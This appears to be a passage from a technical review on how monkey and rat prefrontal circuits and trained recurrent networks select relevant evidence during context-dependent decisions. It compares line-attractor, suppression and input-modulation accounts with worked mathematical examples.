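Aoi and colleagues had analysed the same recordings and placed the rotation later, after a phase of accumulation along a straight line. In their account, the rotation begins at about the time a decoder stops improving at reading the choice, and they conclude that the rotation preserves the information already gathered. They also found that a single population of broadly tuned neurons takes part in both phases.

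The directions in the two studies partly agree. The early choice direction of Soldado-Magraner and colleagues was 35 degrees from the early direction of Aoi and colleagues, and their late direction was 22 degrees from the middle direction of Aoi and colleagues, both much closer than expected by chance. The studies disagree about what turns the activity. In the example above, the state turns 55 degrees between 250 and 750 milliseconds although neither mode rotates, so a turning path isn't enough to establish rotational dynamics. There is stronger evidence that the choice signal moves between directions during a trial than there is for what moves it.

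### Curved lines and turning axes

A choice axis can turn between tasks as well as within a trial. Okazawa and colleagues saw it turn between tasks in parietal recordings, where activity also followed a curve that depended on difficulty. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found a related curve in the frontal inputs. These inputs carried both the signed coherence, which favours one choice or the other, and its size, which measures how easy the trial is. For example, if a coherence $c$ produces the activity $(c, |c|)$, the responses to stimuli from strong left to strong right form a V instead of a straight line.

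Curvature need not impair accumulation. Take the system

$$\dot p = 0, \qquad \dot q = -(q - p^2),$$

in which every point $(p, p^2)$ is a fixed point. The fixed points form a parabola. A pulse that adds 0.1 to $p$ moves the stored total by 0.1 wherever the state is, because only $q$ relaxes afterwards. The direction of the row of fixed points turns by 45 degrees between $p = 0$ and $p = 0.5$, but the selection vector can stay the same throughout.

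An analyst who assumes a straight axis would misinterpret movement along the curve. Suppose the analyst uses the axis $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the direction of the parabola at $p = 0.5$. A pulse at that point moves the state 0.07 along the axis at first and 0.15 in the end, so the recurrent dynamics seem to enlarge the pulse gradually, although the stored total $p$ changed at once. This is a reason for caution about the pulse measurements in rats, though a straight line did account for most of the rats' choice-related activity while the tones played.

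Curvature can also arise when neurons encode a single variable in different ways. If one neuron's firing rate follows $p$ and another's follows $p^2$, the population traces the same parabola. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, attribute curved decision paths to such differences in single neurons' tuning. Their task did not require monkeys to accumulate evidence over time, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to accumulation.

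### A change of regime at commitment

The rat recordings in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* can be used to follow single decisions, whereas the monkey analyses above describe only averages. Thomas Luo, Carlos Brody and colleagues recorded from 12 rats with probes that each picked up about 300 neurons at once. The rats heard randomly timed clicks from the left and right for 0.2 to 1 second, then turned to the side with more clicks. The task has one signal and no context cue, so it tests accumulation but doesn't directly test selection.

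Luo and colleagues used a neural network to estimate how the decision state $\mathbf z$ moves:

$$\dot{\mathbf z} = F(\mathbf z, \mathbf u) + \text{noise},$$

where $\mathbf u$ marks the clicks. The movement in silence, $F(\mathbf z, 0)$, is the autonomous part, and the extra movement when a click arrives, $F(\mathbf z,\mathbf u) - F(\mathbf z, 0)$, is the input-driven part. Clicks are useful here because the gaps between them reveal the autonomous part.

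Two dimensions were enough to describe the decision. At first, the clicks drove most of the state's movement, and the autonomous dynamics were slow in both dimensions. The average path was nearly straight for about 330 milliseconds, but single trials wandered away from it, and nothing pulled them back the way a line attractor would have. Once the autonomous dynamics took over, they carried the state in a nearly perpendicular direction. A restricted version of the method, which allowed only a line attractor or a slow line between two attractors, fitted the 27 analysed sessions less well.

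This is good evidence against a one-dimensional attracting line in these rats, but not against a stored total. Luo and colleagues summarised their data with a model in which a single running total grows until it hits a bound. At that moment, the total stops responding to clicks and each neuron switches to a second weight that determines how strongly it reflects the total. With this model, they could identify this moment of commitment on about 35% of trials.

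The sharp turn at commitment disappears when trials are averaged. Suppose that on every trial the state moves to the right at one unit per 100 milliseconds, then turns upwards at the same speed when the animal commits. If the animal commits at 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds equally often, the average positions are:

| Time | 200 ms | 400 ms | 600 ms | 800 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average position | (2, 0) | (3.3, 0.7) | (4, 2) | (4, 4) |

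Each trial turns through a right angle, but the average over trials follows a smooth arc. Luo and colleagues suggest that this explains the curved averages in many decision studies. Averaging could also partly explain the arcs in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and their two phases of integration.

If activity away from the line does fade slowly, selection by recurrent dynamics becomes harder. In the earlier worked example, an irrelevant pulse initially moves activity half a unit along the choice axis, and the dynamics reverse this error as the pulse's other component decays. After 750 milliseconds, almost none of the error remains if the decay has a time constant of 100 milliseconds, but about 0.24 of a unit, nearly half, remains if the time constant is one second. However, irrelevant evidence might not move activity along the second slow dimension found in the rats, and only a task that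 includes such evidence could test this.

The change of direction also differs between brain areas. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex took part mainly in accumulation, whereas those in the frontal orienting fields contributed about equally before and after commitment, so we should expect a steadier choice signal in the frontal orienting fields. Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022), in *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, recorded there while the evidence changed during a trial, so that rats sometimes changed their minds. The neurons encoded the evidence throughout the decision, and a model fitted only to the rats' behaviour could explain reversals in the neurons' firing rates as changes of mind. Five of the seven rats recorded by Pagan and colleagues had electrodes in the frontal orienting fields, which may be one reason a single straight axis worked well in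 that study.

Monkeys may go through a similar transition. In *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022) analysed the activity of cells in monkeys' premotor, motor and prefrontal cortex and in the globus pallidus, a structure deep in the brain. One of its four strongest components marked a transition from deliberation to commitment. Others reflected how evidence was converted into a choice and the growing urgency to decide.

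### Evidence that passes along a sequence of neurons

A line attractor requires some neurons to stay active for as long as the animal remembers the total. Brown, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences*, examined recordings that lacked this sustained activity. Mice ran along a virtual corridor while towers appeared on both sides, then earned a reward for turning towards the side with more towers. As in the rats' click task, there was no context cue. The 14,247 neurons, from four brain regions, fired one after another as the mouse advanced, and many fired only in the left-choice sequence or only in the right-choice sequence.

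Their first model has two competing chains of neurons, one for each side. A signal for the mouse's position switches on one pair of neurons at a time. Within the pair, each neuron excites itself and inhibits the other, as in the two-group circuit of the first section, and the difference between them holds the total. When the mouse moves on, the active pair passes its activity to the next pair. If the total is 3, the activity might change like this:

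$$(6.5,\ 3.5,\ 0,\ 0) \;\rightarrow\; (0,\ 0,\ 6.5,\ 3.5).$$

The total is the same, but the direction that stores it has changed from $(1,-1,0,0)$ to the perpendicular direction $(0,0,1,-1)$, so a fixed choice axis would be the wrong description of this circuit. The circuit still needs fine-tuned connections at every position because each pair has to hold the total without losing or inflating it. In effect, the model replaces one long-lasting line attractor with a series of short-lived ones.

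Their second model stores the total in the location of a bump of activity. At each position, a row of neurons represents different totals, and a tower on one side moves the bump in one direction along the row. In the chains, a neuron should fire more (or less) the more the evidence favours its side, whereas in the bump model each neuron should fire most at a particular total and less at totals above or below it.

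Most evidence-tuned neurons in the anterior cingulate and retrosplenial cortex behaved like those in the chain model, and most of those in the hippocampus behaved like those in the bump model. In both cortical areas, the graded signal became a binary choice signal late in the corridor. Brown and colleagues can reproduce this change by making the accumulator slightly unstable, which moves it towards the saddle of the noise-free network, or by adding cells that encode only which side has more evidence.

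These recordings can't establish that the sequences accumulate the evidence. Another area could hold the total with ordinary persistent activity, and the sequential neurons could combine it with the mouse's position. The mouse's position also changes throughout the trial, unlike that of a monkey staring at a fixed point. Brown and colleagues argue that time could take the place of position. Networks that Zhang, Liu and Chen trained to remember a context rule over a delay produced sequences without movement, although the standard version of the task has no such delay.

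### Warping the representation of the irrelevant input

If the activity need not settle on a line, it helps to have a way of studying selection that doesn't begin with fixed points. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, ask how far the network's state at each moment would move if one of the signals were slightly stronger. For signal $i$, this sensitivity $\mathbf a_i$ follows

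$$\dot{\mathbf a}_i = \left(-1 + J\,D(t)\right)\mathbf a_i + \mathbf b_i,$$

where $J$ holds the recurrent connections, $\mathbf b_i$ the input connections of the signal, and $D(t)$ the slopes of the units' response curves at the state the network has reached. The matrix in brackets is the one that researchers use for linearisation, but here it follows the network's actual path instead of staying at a fixed point.

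They trained a network to report the sign of the relevant signal at the end of a noisy trial. In each context, the network's possible states formed a three-dimensional surface, with one dimension for each signal and one for time. At the start of a trial, the network was about equally sensitive to both signals. By the time it answered, its sensitivity to the irrelevant signal had shrunk, so states that differed only in that signal lay close together. The surface had also stretched along the relevant signal near the boundary between the two choices.

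A line attractor can make a representation lopsided too. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with steady input and the distance from the line decaying at rate $L$, the lengths of the two sensitivities, in units of $1/L$, are:

| Time | $0.1/L$ | $1/L$ | $10/L$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant signal | 0.11 | 0.93 | 9.6 |
| Irrelevant signal | 0.11 | 0.71 | 1.1 |

The relevant signal keeps moving the state along the line, while the effect of the irrelevant signal levels off. But in the linear example, sensitivity to the irrelevant signal never falls while the input lasts. It does fall in the trained network, so the cause must involve something the linear example leaves out, such as a change in the units' slopes as the decision develops.

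Although the method doesn't rely on fixed points, this network's states did settle onto planes of stable points by the end of the trial. The leading pattern in its recurrent connections also became more aligned with the relevant signal's sensitivity and less with the irrelevant one's, roughly as we would expect from a selection vector. Pellegrino and Chadwick calculated the surface for one fixed sequence of noise at a time, so they have not yet described how it varies from trial to trial. They also point out that networks with different connections can have the same geometry, so finding a warped representation in a brain would not tell us whether a line attractor produced it.

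## Whether irrelevant evidence is suppressed in prefrontal cortex

Pellegrino and Chadwick's trained network became less sensitive to the irrelevant signal as it reached a decision. Researchers analysing the same recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex disagree about whether this happens there too. Mante and colleagues used regression and found that irrelevant signals were nearly as strong as relevant ones, except that they couldn't separate monkey F's colour signals from its choices. Aoi and colleagues used a more flexible regression, and their decoder's estimates of a signal were only slightly closer to zero when the signal was irrelevant. Langdon and Engel fitted their latent circuit to the recordings and found that motion and colour signals were significantly weaker in both monkeys when they were irrelevant.

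Both findings can be true because each method measures the irrelevant signal along a different direction in the same neural activity. Determining which direction matters for the monkeys' choices is harder.

### Fitting the circuit to the monkeys' neurons

The data set contains 727 neurons from monkey A and 574 from monkey F. Langdon and Engel fitted only neurons with at least four correct trials in each of the 72 conditions. They averaged each neuron's responses over the correct trials of each condition and subtracted the part that was the same in all conditions. They then kept the principal components that explained half of the remaining variance, 40 for monkey A and 31 for monkey F.

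An eight-node circuit can't reproduce activity with so many dimensions, and the fits that captured more of the activity performed the task less well. Langdon and Engel therefore changed the quantity that the fit minimises to

$$L = \sum \left( \lambda\,\frac{\lVert y - QQ^Ty\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert} + \frac{\lVert Q^T(y-b) - x\rVert}{\lVert Q^Ty\rVert} + \frac{\lVert z - w_{\text{out}}\,x\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert} \right),$$

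summed over conditions and times. The symbols are the same as in the earlier fit, except that $y$ is now the recorded activity, $z$ corresponds to the monkey's choice, and $b$ is a constant offset. The first term measures how much activity lies outside the circuit's eight directions. The second measures how badly the circuit reproduces the activity inside them, and the third how badly it reproduces the choice. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 after trying a range of values.

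| | Monkey A | Monkey F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons in the data set | 727 | 574 |
| Neurons fitted | 483 | 323 |
| Share of variance inside the circuit's directions | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Fit to the activity inside those directions ($r^2$) | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Share of variance without recurrent connections | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The circuit therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance in monkey A and a twentieth in monkey F. Along the circuit's directions, motion and colour signals were weaker when they were irrelevant ($p < 0.0001$ for each signal in each monkey). In the fitted connections, the context nodes inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes, as in the trained networks.

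The last row of the table comes from a second fit, in which Langdon and Engel set all recurrent connections to zero. In this fit, irrelevant signals were less suppressed, much as in the regression studies. Langdon and Engel conclude that regression misses the suppression because it leaves out the interactions between task variables.

This explains the difference between the methods, but the drop in variance is weak evidence about which one has found the right motion axis. Without recurrent connections, a motion node can only follow its own input, which is the same in both contexts, so the fit is restricted to directions in which motion is equally strong in both. Evidence also cannot reach the choice nodes, although the coming eye movement was the strongest signal in these recordings. Much of the gain from 0.6% to 11.0% probably comes from describing the choice.

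### One population, two axes

Suppose motion of strength $m$ changes the activity by $(1, 3)m$ when it is relevant and by $(0, 3)m$ when it is irrelevant, and only the first coordinate drives the choice. A regression with one motion coefficient per neuron for both contexts yields the average, $(0.5, 3)$. Scaled to length one, this is about $(0.16, 0.99)$.

| Axis | Relevant motion | Irrelevant motion | Effect on the choice of a push of length 1 |
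| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, (0.16, 0.99) | 3.12 | 2.96 | 0.16 |
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Irrelevant motion is 95% as strong as relevant motion along the regression axis but absent along the axis that drives the choice. A decoder trained to read motion in both contexts would gain even less from using the first coordinate, because dividing the second coordinate by three gives $m$ in either context.

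In Langdon and Engel's 50-unit network, perturbing activity along the latent circuit's motion axis shifted the network's choices. An equal perturbation along the decoder's axis hardly changed them, although the decoder explained 53% of the variance in motion coherence on new trials.

An analyst who relied on the decoder would have wrongly ruled out inhibition in this network. The result is weaker evidence about the monkeys, because the eight directions captured nearly all of the network's activity but only about a tenth of the variance in the monkeys. Some of the monkeys' remaining activity could also affect their choices.

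### What the circuit model takes for granted

The latent circuit's assumptions favour suppression. Its nodes respond linearly except when they are silent, and its motion and colour inputs are the same in both contexts, so it can treat a signal differently in the two contexts only if different nodes are silent in each. Any fitted circuit that performs the task is therefore likely to silence the irrelevant sensory nodes, even if the monkeys' neurons do not suppress irrelevant evidence.

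The recordings contain directions in which the activity behaves like such a circuit, which is more informative. When Langdon and Engel shuffled the monkeys' responses between conditions, the fitted connections varied more, so the real responses constrain the circuit. But any area that carries the choice must have a direction without irrelevant evidence, because the choice axis is one. To support the claim of suppression, the recordings would need to contain a direction that carries motion evidence when motion is relevant and loses it when motion is irrelevant.

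A useful control would be to fit the same latent circuit to networks that select relevant evidence without suppressing irrelevant evidence. Pagan and colleagues have built such networks, with input vectors that stay the same in both contexts. If fitting it also produced suppressed motion axes in those networks, finding them in monkeys would be much weaker evidence of suppression.

The linear models that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted to the same recordings can account for selection in two ways without silencing the irrelevant input. In the models with fixed recurrent dynamics, the irrelevant inputs in monkey A were 38% weaker than the relevant ones for motion and 22% weaker for colour after the first 200 milliseconds. The input directions also turned between contexts, by 33 degrees for motion and 25 degrees for colour. An input that is 38% weaker and turned by 33 degrees still has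 about half of its original strength along its original direction, since $0.62 \times \cos 33° = 0.52$. These modest changes were enough to produce all of the selection in the model.

The other class of models fit the data equally well with identical inputs in both contexts. In these models, the recurrent dynamics sustained a pulse of relevant evidence for a while, but a pulse of irrelevant evidence decayed quickly. Irrelevant activity would therefore be weak late in the trial even though it had entered the prefrontal cortex at full strength. This means weak irrelevant activity could result from a weaker input, inhibition inside the prefrontal cortex, or faster decay.

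### Trials on which the monkeys erred

Langdon and Engel couldn't push the monkeys' activity along an axis, so they examined error trials instead. If suppression keeps irrelevant evidence out of the choice, it should be weaker on trials when the monkey chooses wrongly. They tested this on conflicting trials, in which motion and colour favour different targets, because errors on those trials are more likely to come from a failure to select the right signal.

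The prediction held in both contexts for both monkeys, with $p$ values from 0.0086 down to less than $10^{-10}$. However, the data were limited. Only 16 conditions in monkey A and 26 in monkey F had at least one error trial for every neuron analysed, so some neurons contributed only one trial to a condition.

A choice signal could also produce this result. Suppose that motion favouring choice 1 always produces activity of 0.5 along the motion axis, with no suppression. Suppose also that the axis picks up a little of the choice signal, which adds 0.2 when the monkey chooses target 1 and subtracts 0.2 when it chooses target 2.

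| Trials | Motion signal | Choice signal | Measured activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion relevant, correct choice | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.7 |
| Motion irrelevant, correct choices, averaged over colour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Motion irrelevant and in conflict with colour, correct choice | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Motion irrelevant and in conflict with colour, wrong choice | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.7 |

The motion signal never changes, yet irrelevant motion looks weaker than relevant motion, and the difference disappears on errors.

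Mixing signals in this way has already distorted one analysis of these recordings. In 2022, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues reported that the irrelevant signal was compressed in monkeys, as it was in human brain scans. *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from both the 2013 and the 2022 studies, proposed another explanation. The 2022 analysis labelled trials by the direction and colour of the dots. Each direction of motion always corresponded to the same eye movement, so the strong eye-movement signal inflated the motion signal when motion was relevant but not when it was irrelevant. Simulated data with uncompressed inputs showed the same apparent compression. The human scans don't have this problem, because the experimenters had balanced the response against the features of the trees.

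Langdon and Engel's analysis is better protected against mistaking choice signals for motion evidence, because their method makes the motion axis perpendicular to the choice axis. They also report that a correlation with choice doesn't explain the suppression. However, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found a second, transient choice signal in another direction, which followed only the relevant evidence. If the motion axis overlapped with that direction, the table above would still apply. One could test for this overlap by checking whether colour evidence appears on the motion axis during colour trials.

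Aoi and colleagues explain the errors differently. They doubt that the monkeys often confused the two rules, because their decoder could read the correct context from the neural activity on the great majority of error trials. In monkey A, the decoded stimulus on error trials had the opposite sign from the real one, as if the animal had misperceived the dots. This analysis covered only the weakest coherences, because only those had enough errors.

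The two accounts could both be true, since a monkey could represent the context correctly and still inhibit the irrelevant evidence incompletely on some trials. But weak stimuli cause errors even when selection is perfect, so the error-trial test is decent evidence that activity along the circuit's axes is related to behaviour, and weaker evidence that failed suppression caused the errors.

### A weaker signal can have the larger effect

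Pagan and colleagues argue that a weaker representation of irrelevant evidence in decision areas does not show that the brain filters it out early, because the effect of a pulse also depends on the selection vector. In the earlier example, an input vector that left the decision unchanged was four times as long as one that changed it. The inference they object to is common, and Takagi and colleagues (2021) drew it from human recordings.

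A signal can also be weaker when it is irrelevant even though the weakening is not why it has no effect. Suppose two neurons project to the cells that make the choice, one exciting them and the other inhibiting them. When the evidence is relevant, it raises both neurons' rates by 4 spikes per second, and each spike from the inhibitory neuron has half the effect of one from the excitatory neuron, so the net effect is $4 - 2 = 2$. When the same evidence is irrelevant, it raises both rates by 3, and the two neurons' spikes have equal and opposite effects, so the net effect is $3 - 3 = 0$. Recordings would show that the signal is a quarter weaker when it is irrelevant, but it would have no effect even at full strength, since $4 - 4 = 0$. Selection in this example therefore depends on the change in the connections' effect, not on the weakening.

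The objection applies most directly to measurements of total strength. Langdon and Engel instead measure the signal along an axis that drives the choice in their fitted circuit. If the circuit is right, weaker activity along that axis does mean a smaller effect on the choice. But the argument that this axis drives the monkey's choices depends on the circuit, where the weakening comes from inhibition within the prefrontal cortex because the inputs can't change with context. Activity along the axis could be just as weak if the evidence were already weakened when it arrived. Barbosa and colleagues found almost no irrelevant signal in the prefrontal cortex of their rats, as would be expected if the evidence were severely weakened before reaching this area.

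Researchers on both sides accept that irrelevant evidence reaches the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. They disagree about whether the part that could drive a choice is missing, or is present and then discarded by the recurrent dynamics. The regression results can't rule out inhibition, because even a strong signal may lie in directions that don't affect the choice. The latent circuit results make inhibition a serious possibility in the monkeys but don't establish it, because the model's design favours suppression and a choice signal could account for part of the result.

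### What a perturbation would have to show

An experimenter could settle much of this by shifting an animal's neural activity along a chosen axis, as Langdon and Engel did in their network. The existing recordings can't provide the axes, because most of the units come from separate sessions. The experimenter would have to record many neurons at once, estimate the motion axes of both the decoder and the latent circuit, and shift activity equally along each.

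The push has to take place in both contexts. In the simplest inhibitory circuit, inhibition stops motion evidence from activating the motion nodes, but the connection from those nodes to the choice nodes stays the same. Activity that the experimenter adds to the motion nodes should therefore affect the choice even on colour trials. If the recurrent dynamics select the evidence, the added activity should affect the choice only on motion trials:

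| What is true of the axis | Push on motion trials | Push on colour trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It carries motion but doesn't drive the choice | no effect | no effect |
| It drives the choice, and inhibition keeps irrelevant motion off it | shifts choices | shifts choices |
| It drives the choice, and the recurrent dynamics discard irrelevant motion | shifts choices | no lasting effect |

Experimenters have to match the size of the push on motion and colour trials by the change in the neurons' activity, not by the strength of the stimulation. Suppose that a motion node receives an input of 0.5 and, on colour trials, inhibition of 0.7. Stimulation that adds 0.4 to the input raises the node's activity from 0.5 to 0.9 on motion trials, but only from 0 to 0.2 on colour trials, because it first has to overcome the inhibition. Choices would shift half as much on colour trials, and the experimenter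 could mistake this for selection by the recurrent dynamics.

An experiment that pushes neural activity along the motion axis also needs control pushes of equal size in unrelated directions. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* reviews evidence that neurons which don't clearly encode the stimulus or the choice can still affect decisions. A push along the motion axis that also changed the activity of these neurons could change choices even if the motion axis itself had no effect.

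Even if pushing activity along the axis changed the monkey's choices, this would show only that the axis drives them. To show that inhibition selects the relevant evidence, an experimenter would also have to weaken the inhibition during the task. Colour should then bias the monkey's choices on motion trials, most visibly when motion is weak and favours the opposite target from colour. Colour had this effect in Langdon and Engel's network when they weakened the corresponding connections.

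## Which measurements can tell the mechanisms apart

Pushing an animal's neural activity along chosen axes would be the most informative test of how it selects evidence, but most studies compare networks and animals in easier ways. For this purpose, a comparison is only useful if it excludes some of the mechanisms. Here are the usual tests, ranked from weakest to strongest by what they can exclude:

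| Test | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychometric curves | a large leak of irrelevant evidence | how the subject selects |
| Average trajectories | a filter that removes all irrelevant evidence before the recorded area; a choice axis that turns a long way between contexts | whether context changes the inputs or the recurrent dynamics |
| Fits to single neurons | linear models in which context changes neither | the same question |
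| Responses to single pulses | purely fast or purely slow selection | whether slow selection comes from changed dynamics or from indirectly changed inputs |
| Perturbations of neurons | recurrent dynamics that stay the same, or that change | little, if the pushes cover enough directions in both contexts |

### Choices and average trajectories

A psychometric curve plots how often a subject picks one answer against the strength of the evidence. Suppose a subject adds up $T$ draws of each signal but gives the irrelevant signal a fraction $\ell$ of the relevant signal's weight. If both signals have noise $s$ and coherences $c_r$ and $c_i$, then

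$$P(\text{choice 1}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(c_r + \ell\,c_i)\sqrt T}{s\sqrt{1+\ell^2}}\right).$$

The mechanism affects the curve only through $\ell$, which is easy to estimate from choices. With 75 steps and a noise of 1, a subject with $\ell = 0.1$ follows an irrelevant coherence of 0.5 on 67% of trials when the relevant coherence is zero. A subject without a leak would follow it on 50%, so a few hundred trials are enough to detect the difference. But a network anywhere in the triangle of mechanisms can have the same small $\ell$, so a match between a network's curves and an animal's is almost no evidence about mechanism.

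Average trajectories rule out more mechanisms, including a choice axis that turns with context, which the 2013 study used them to exclude. But they can't distinguish changed inputs from changed dynamics, as Pagan and colleagues showed with engineered networks. The linear models that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted to the monkeys' neural activity lead to the same conclusion. A model whose inputs changed with context reproduced the monkeys' trajectories, and its motion and colour signals looked nearly the same in both contexts.

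More detailed geometric measures might help. In the trained network of Pellegrino and Chadwick, neurons that helped represent the relevant signal also tended to help represent time, but there was no such correlation for the irrelevant signal. Researchers could look for this pattern in recordings, but finding it would be weak evidence for any one mechanism, because networks with different connections can share a geometry.

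### Two linear models that fit equally well

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues tried to replace resemblance with a quantitative fit. For monkey A, their data were the average responses of 727 units in 36 combinations of motion and colour, two contexts and 15 time steps. That makes 785,160 numbers, which they fitted with models of about 13,000 to 15,000 parameters. They fitted both contexts together and varied what the context could change:

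| Context can change | Fit to the monkey data |
| --- | --- |
| only the starting state | much worse than the others |
| the recurrent dynamics | good |
| the directions and strengths of the inputs | equally good |
| both the dynamics and the inputs | equally good |

The models were compared by cross-validation, leaving out one of the 36 combinations of motion and color at a time and predicting it from the rest. For example, to predict strong rightward motion with weakly red dots, a model combines the effect of that motion, learned from the five other combinations that include it, with the effect of weak red, learned the same way. Cross-validation also determined the size of the models. The best ones had 13 to 18 hidden variables and three input dimensions for each signal, and models with one-dimensional inputs did worse.

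Cross-validation on left-out combinations of motion and colour guards well against overfitting, but it is less suited to choosing between mechanisms. Every linear model predicts a left-out combination by adding the effects of motion and colour, whether the context acts on the inputs or on the dynamics. Cross-validation therefore mostly tests whether the two effects add within a context.

Poor optimisation doesn't explain the tie either. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted 100 models of each class from random starting values, and the mechanism was consistent within each class. They had to add a small penalty on strong inputs to get this consistency, because with a weaker penalty, different starting values led to different solutions.

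In the models with fixed dynamics, modest changes in the inputs were enough, as described earlier. Some studies of attention have found effects of this size in sensory areas, and others have found weaker or stronger ones.

All the good models explained about 27% of the variance in the responses. The figure is low because the researchers did not smooth the responses and included neurons that hardly fired. The more flexible model mentioned earlier did little better, so the unexplained variance is probably mostly noise, and a better model of the averages would not distinguish between the good models.

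The tie arises because the fit has to estimate the inputs as well as the dynamics. Suppose the activity of a one-variable system at four successive steps is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. A leaky system that keeps half of its activity at each step and receives a steady input of 1 reproduces these values exactly. So does a perfect integrator whose input fades from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The fitted models of the monkeys differ in a similar way. The models with fixed dynamics were worse at sustaining a pulse of relevant evidence, but their stronger, longer-lasting inputs compensated for this.

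Recording many neurons at once could help, because trial-to-trial variation in their responses to the same stimulus reveals the dynamics. If the input is the same on every trial, subtracting the average response removes the input's effect and leaves the effects of random disturbances. Half of a disturbance remains after one step in the leaky system, while all of it remains in the integrator. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues suggest combining this kind of analysis with theirs, but few of the monkeys' neurons were recorded together. Even with simultaneous recordings, slow fluctuations in the input would look like slow dynamics.

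### The same fits on a trained network

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues repeated the analysis on the activity of 100 units from a network trained like the 2013 network. This is a valuable control because the input connections of such a network can't change with context, so the correct mechanism is known. Both classes of model again fitted equally well, so an equally good fit doesn't mean that both explanations are equally likely to be true.

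The incorrect models, whose dynamics were fixed, did need a very large number of hidden variables to fit the trained network, and they amplified small disturbances to an extreme degree. Neither class showed these signs when fitted to the monkey data. This slightly favours changed inputs in the monkeys, because if their dynamics changed as the trained network's do, the fixed-dynamics models might have shown the same signs. But we don't know how reliable these signs are. It would help to run the reverse control, fitting models with changing dynamics to a network whose inputs change with context, and check whether they show similar signs.

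As described earlier, the trained network had fewer slow modes than the monkeys' activity and, unlike that activity, showed no sign of two phases of integration. Its inputs for each signal were also largely one-dimensional, whereas the monkeys' inputs had several dimensions.

The network was built with a single fixed input direction for each signal, so the mismatch in the inputs comes from its design. The mismatch in the dynamics is more serious, because training could have produced more slow modes and a second phase but did not. Any study that takes a trained network as a model of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex has to explain these differences, even if the network's trajectories look right.

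### Networks fitted to recordings

One way to avoid this mismatch is to train the network on the recordings themselves. Cohen, DePasquale and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making*, trained a network to reproduce both the monkeys' choices and their neural responses, with one model unit for each recorded neuron. The model included sensory noise, so its accuracy depended on stimulus strength, as the monkeys' did. It preserved both the relevant and the irrelevant evidence, but it had a grid of fixed points for the different stimulus conditions instead of a line attractor.

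A grid may be less of a contradiction than it seems. Suppose that the total leaks slightly and the stimulus stays on:

$$\dot x = -k\,x + m, \qquad \dot y = -L\,y + c,$$

where $m$ is the relevant signal, $c$ the irrelevant one, and $k$ is much smaller than $L$. For every pair of signals the state has one resting place, $(m/k,\ c/L)$, and the 36 combinations of motion and colour give a grid of 36 points. With the stimulus off, the same system has a slow line along $x$, which most analysts would call an approximate line attractor. To compare fixed points across studies, one has to know whether the stimulus was on.

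The rank-one networks that Valente and colleagues fitted to the same recordings explained 66% of the variance in left-out conditions for monkey A, against 27% for the linear models. The two numbers are not comparable because Valente and colleagues first smoothed the responses, kept only their 12 main directions and subtracted the part common to all conditions, which makes the remaining activity much easier to predict.

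Rank-one networks, which can use only input modulation in terms of firing rates, fit the monkey recordings well. The linear models with changed dynamics also fit them well, so we can't conclude from the rank-one fit that the monkeys use input modulation.

A low-rank model that fits well may also leave out connections that matter. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) examines networks trained by reinforcement learning to integrate continually and choose actions. A low-rank core produced the main pattern of activity in these networks, but they needed the remaining connections to be accurate and to cope with unfamiliar inputs. If brains are similar, a rank-one model could describe a monkey's decisions under the usual conditions and fail when the irrelevant signal is unusually strong.

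Newer methods let the fitted connections depend on context. *JEDI* (2026) infers recurrent weights that vary with context and reproduce the full time series of a population's activity. To show how a network selects evidence, such a method would also have to let the inputs vary with context. If only the weights can vary, every effect of context will appear in the fit as a change in the recurrent dynamics.

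### Neurons that nobody recorded

All of these fits use recordings from a tiny part of the circuit. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this by simulating two circuits that integrate a signal. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity triggers the next and no pattern sustains itself. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to the recordings.

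Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a line attractor. Researchers sometimes measure this with the score $\log_2(\tau_1/\tau_2)$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two longest time constants, and treat a value above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both fits scored above 6, so the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. This result was wrong for the chain, which has no line attractor. A model with five variables can't contain a long chain, so it can only produce a long memory by giving one variable a long time constant.

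The effect appears with just two neurons. Let neuron 1 excite neuron 2 with strength $g$, and let neither excite itself:

$$\tau\dot z_1 = -z_1 + \xi_1, \qquad \tau\dot z_2 = -z_2 + g\,z_1 + \xi_2,$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are independent noise of equal strength. Suppose we record only neuron 2 and fit it with a neuron that excites itself with strength $a$. Applying the formula of Qian and colleagues for the best estimate after a long recording gives

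$$a = \frac{g^2}{2+g^2}.$$

If $g$ is 4, the estimate is 0.89. With a $\tau$ of 100 milliseconds, we would infer a memory of 900 milliseconds in a neuron whose actual memory is only 100 milliseconds, because the fit attributes the slow input from the unrecorded neuron to recurrent excitation.

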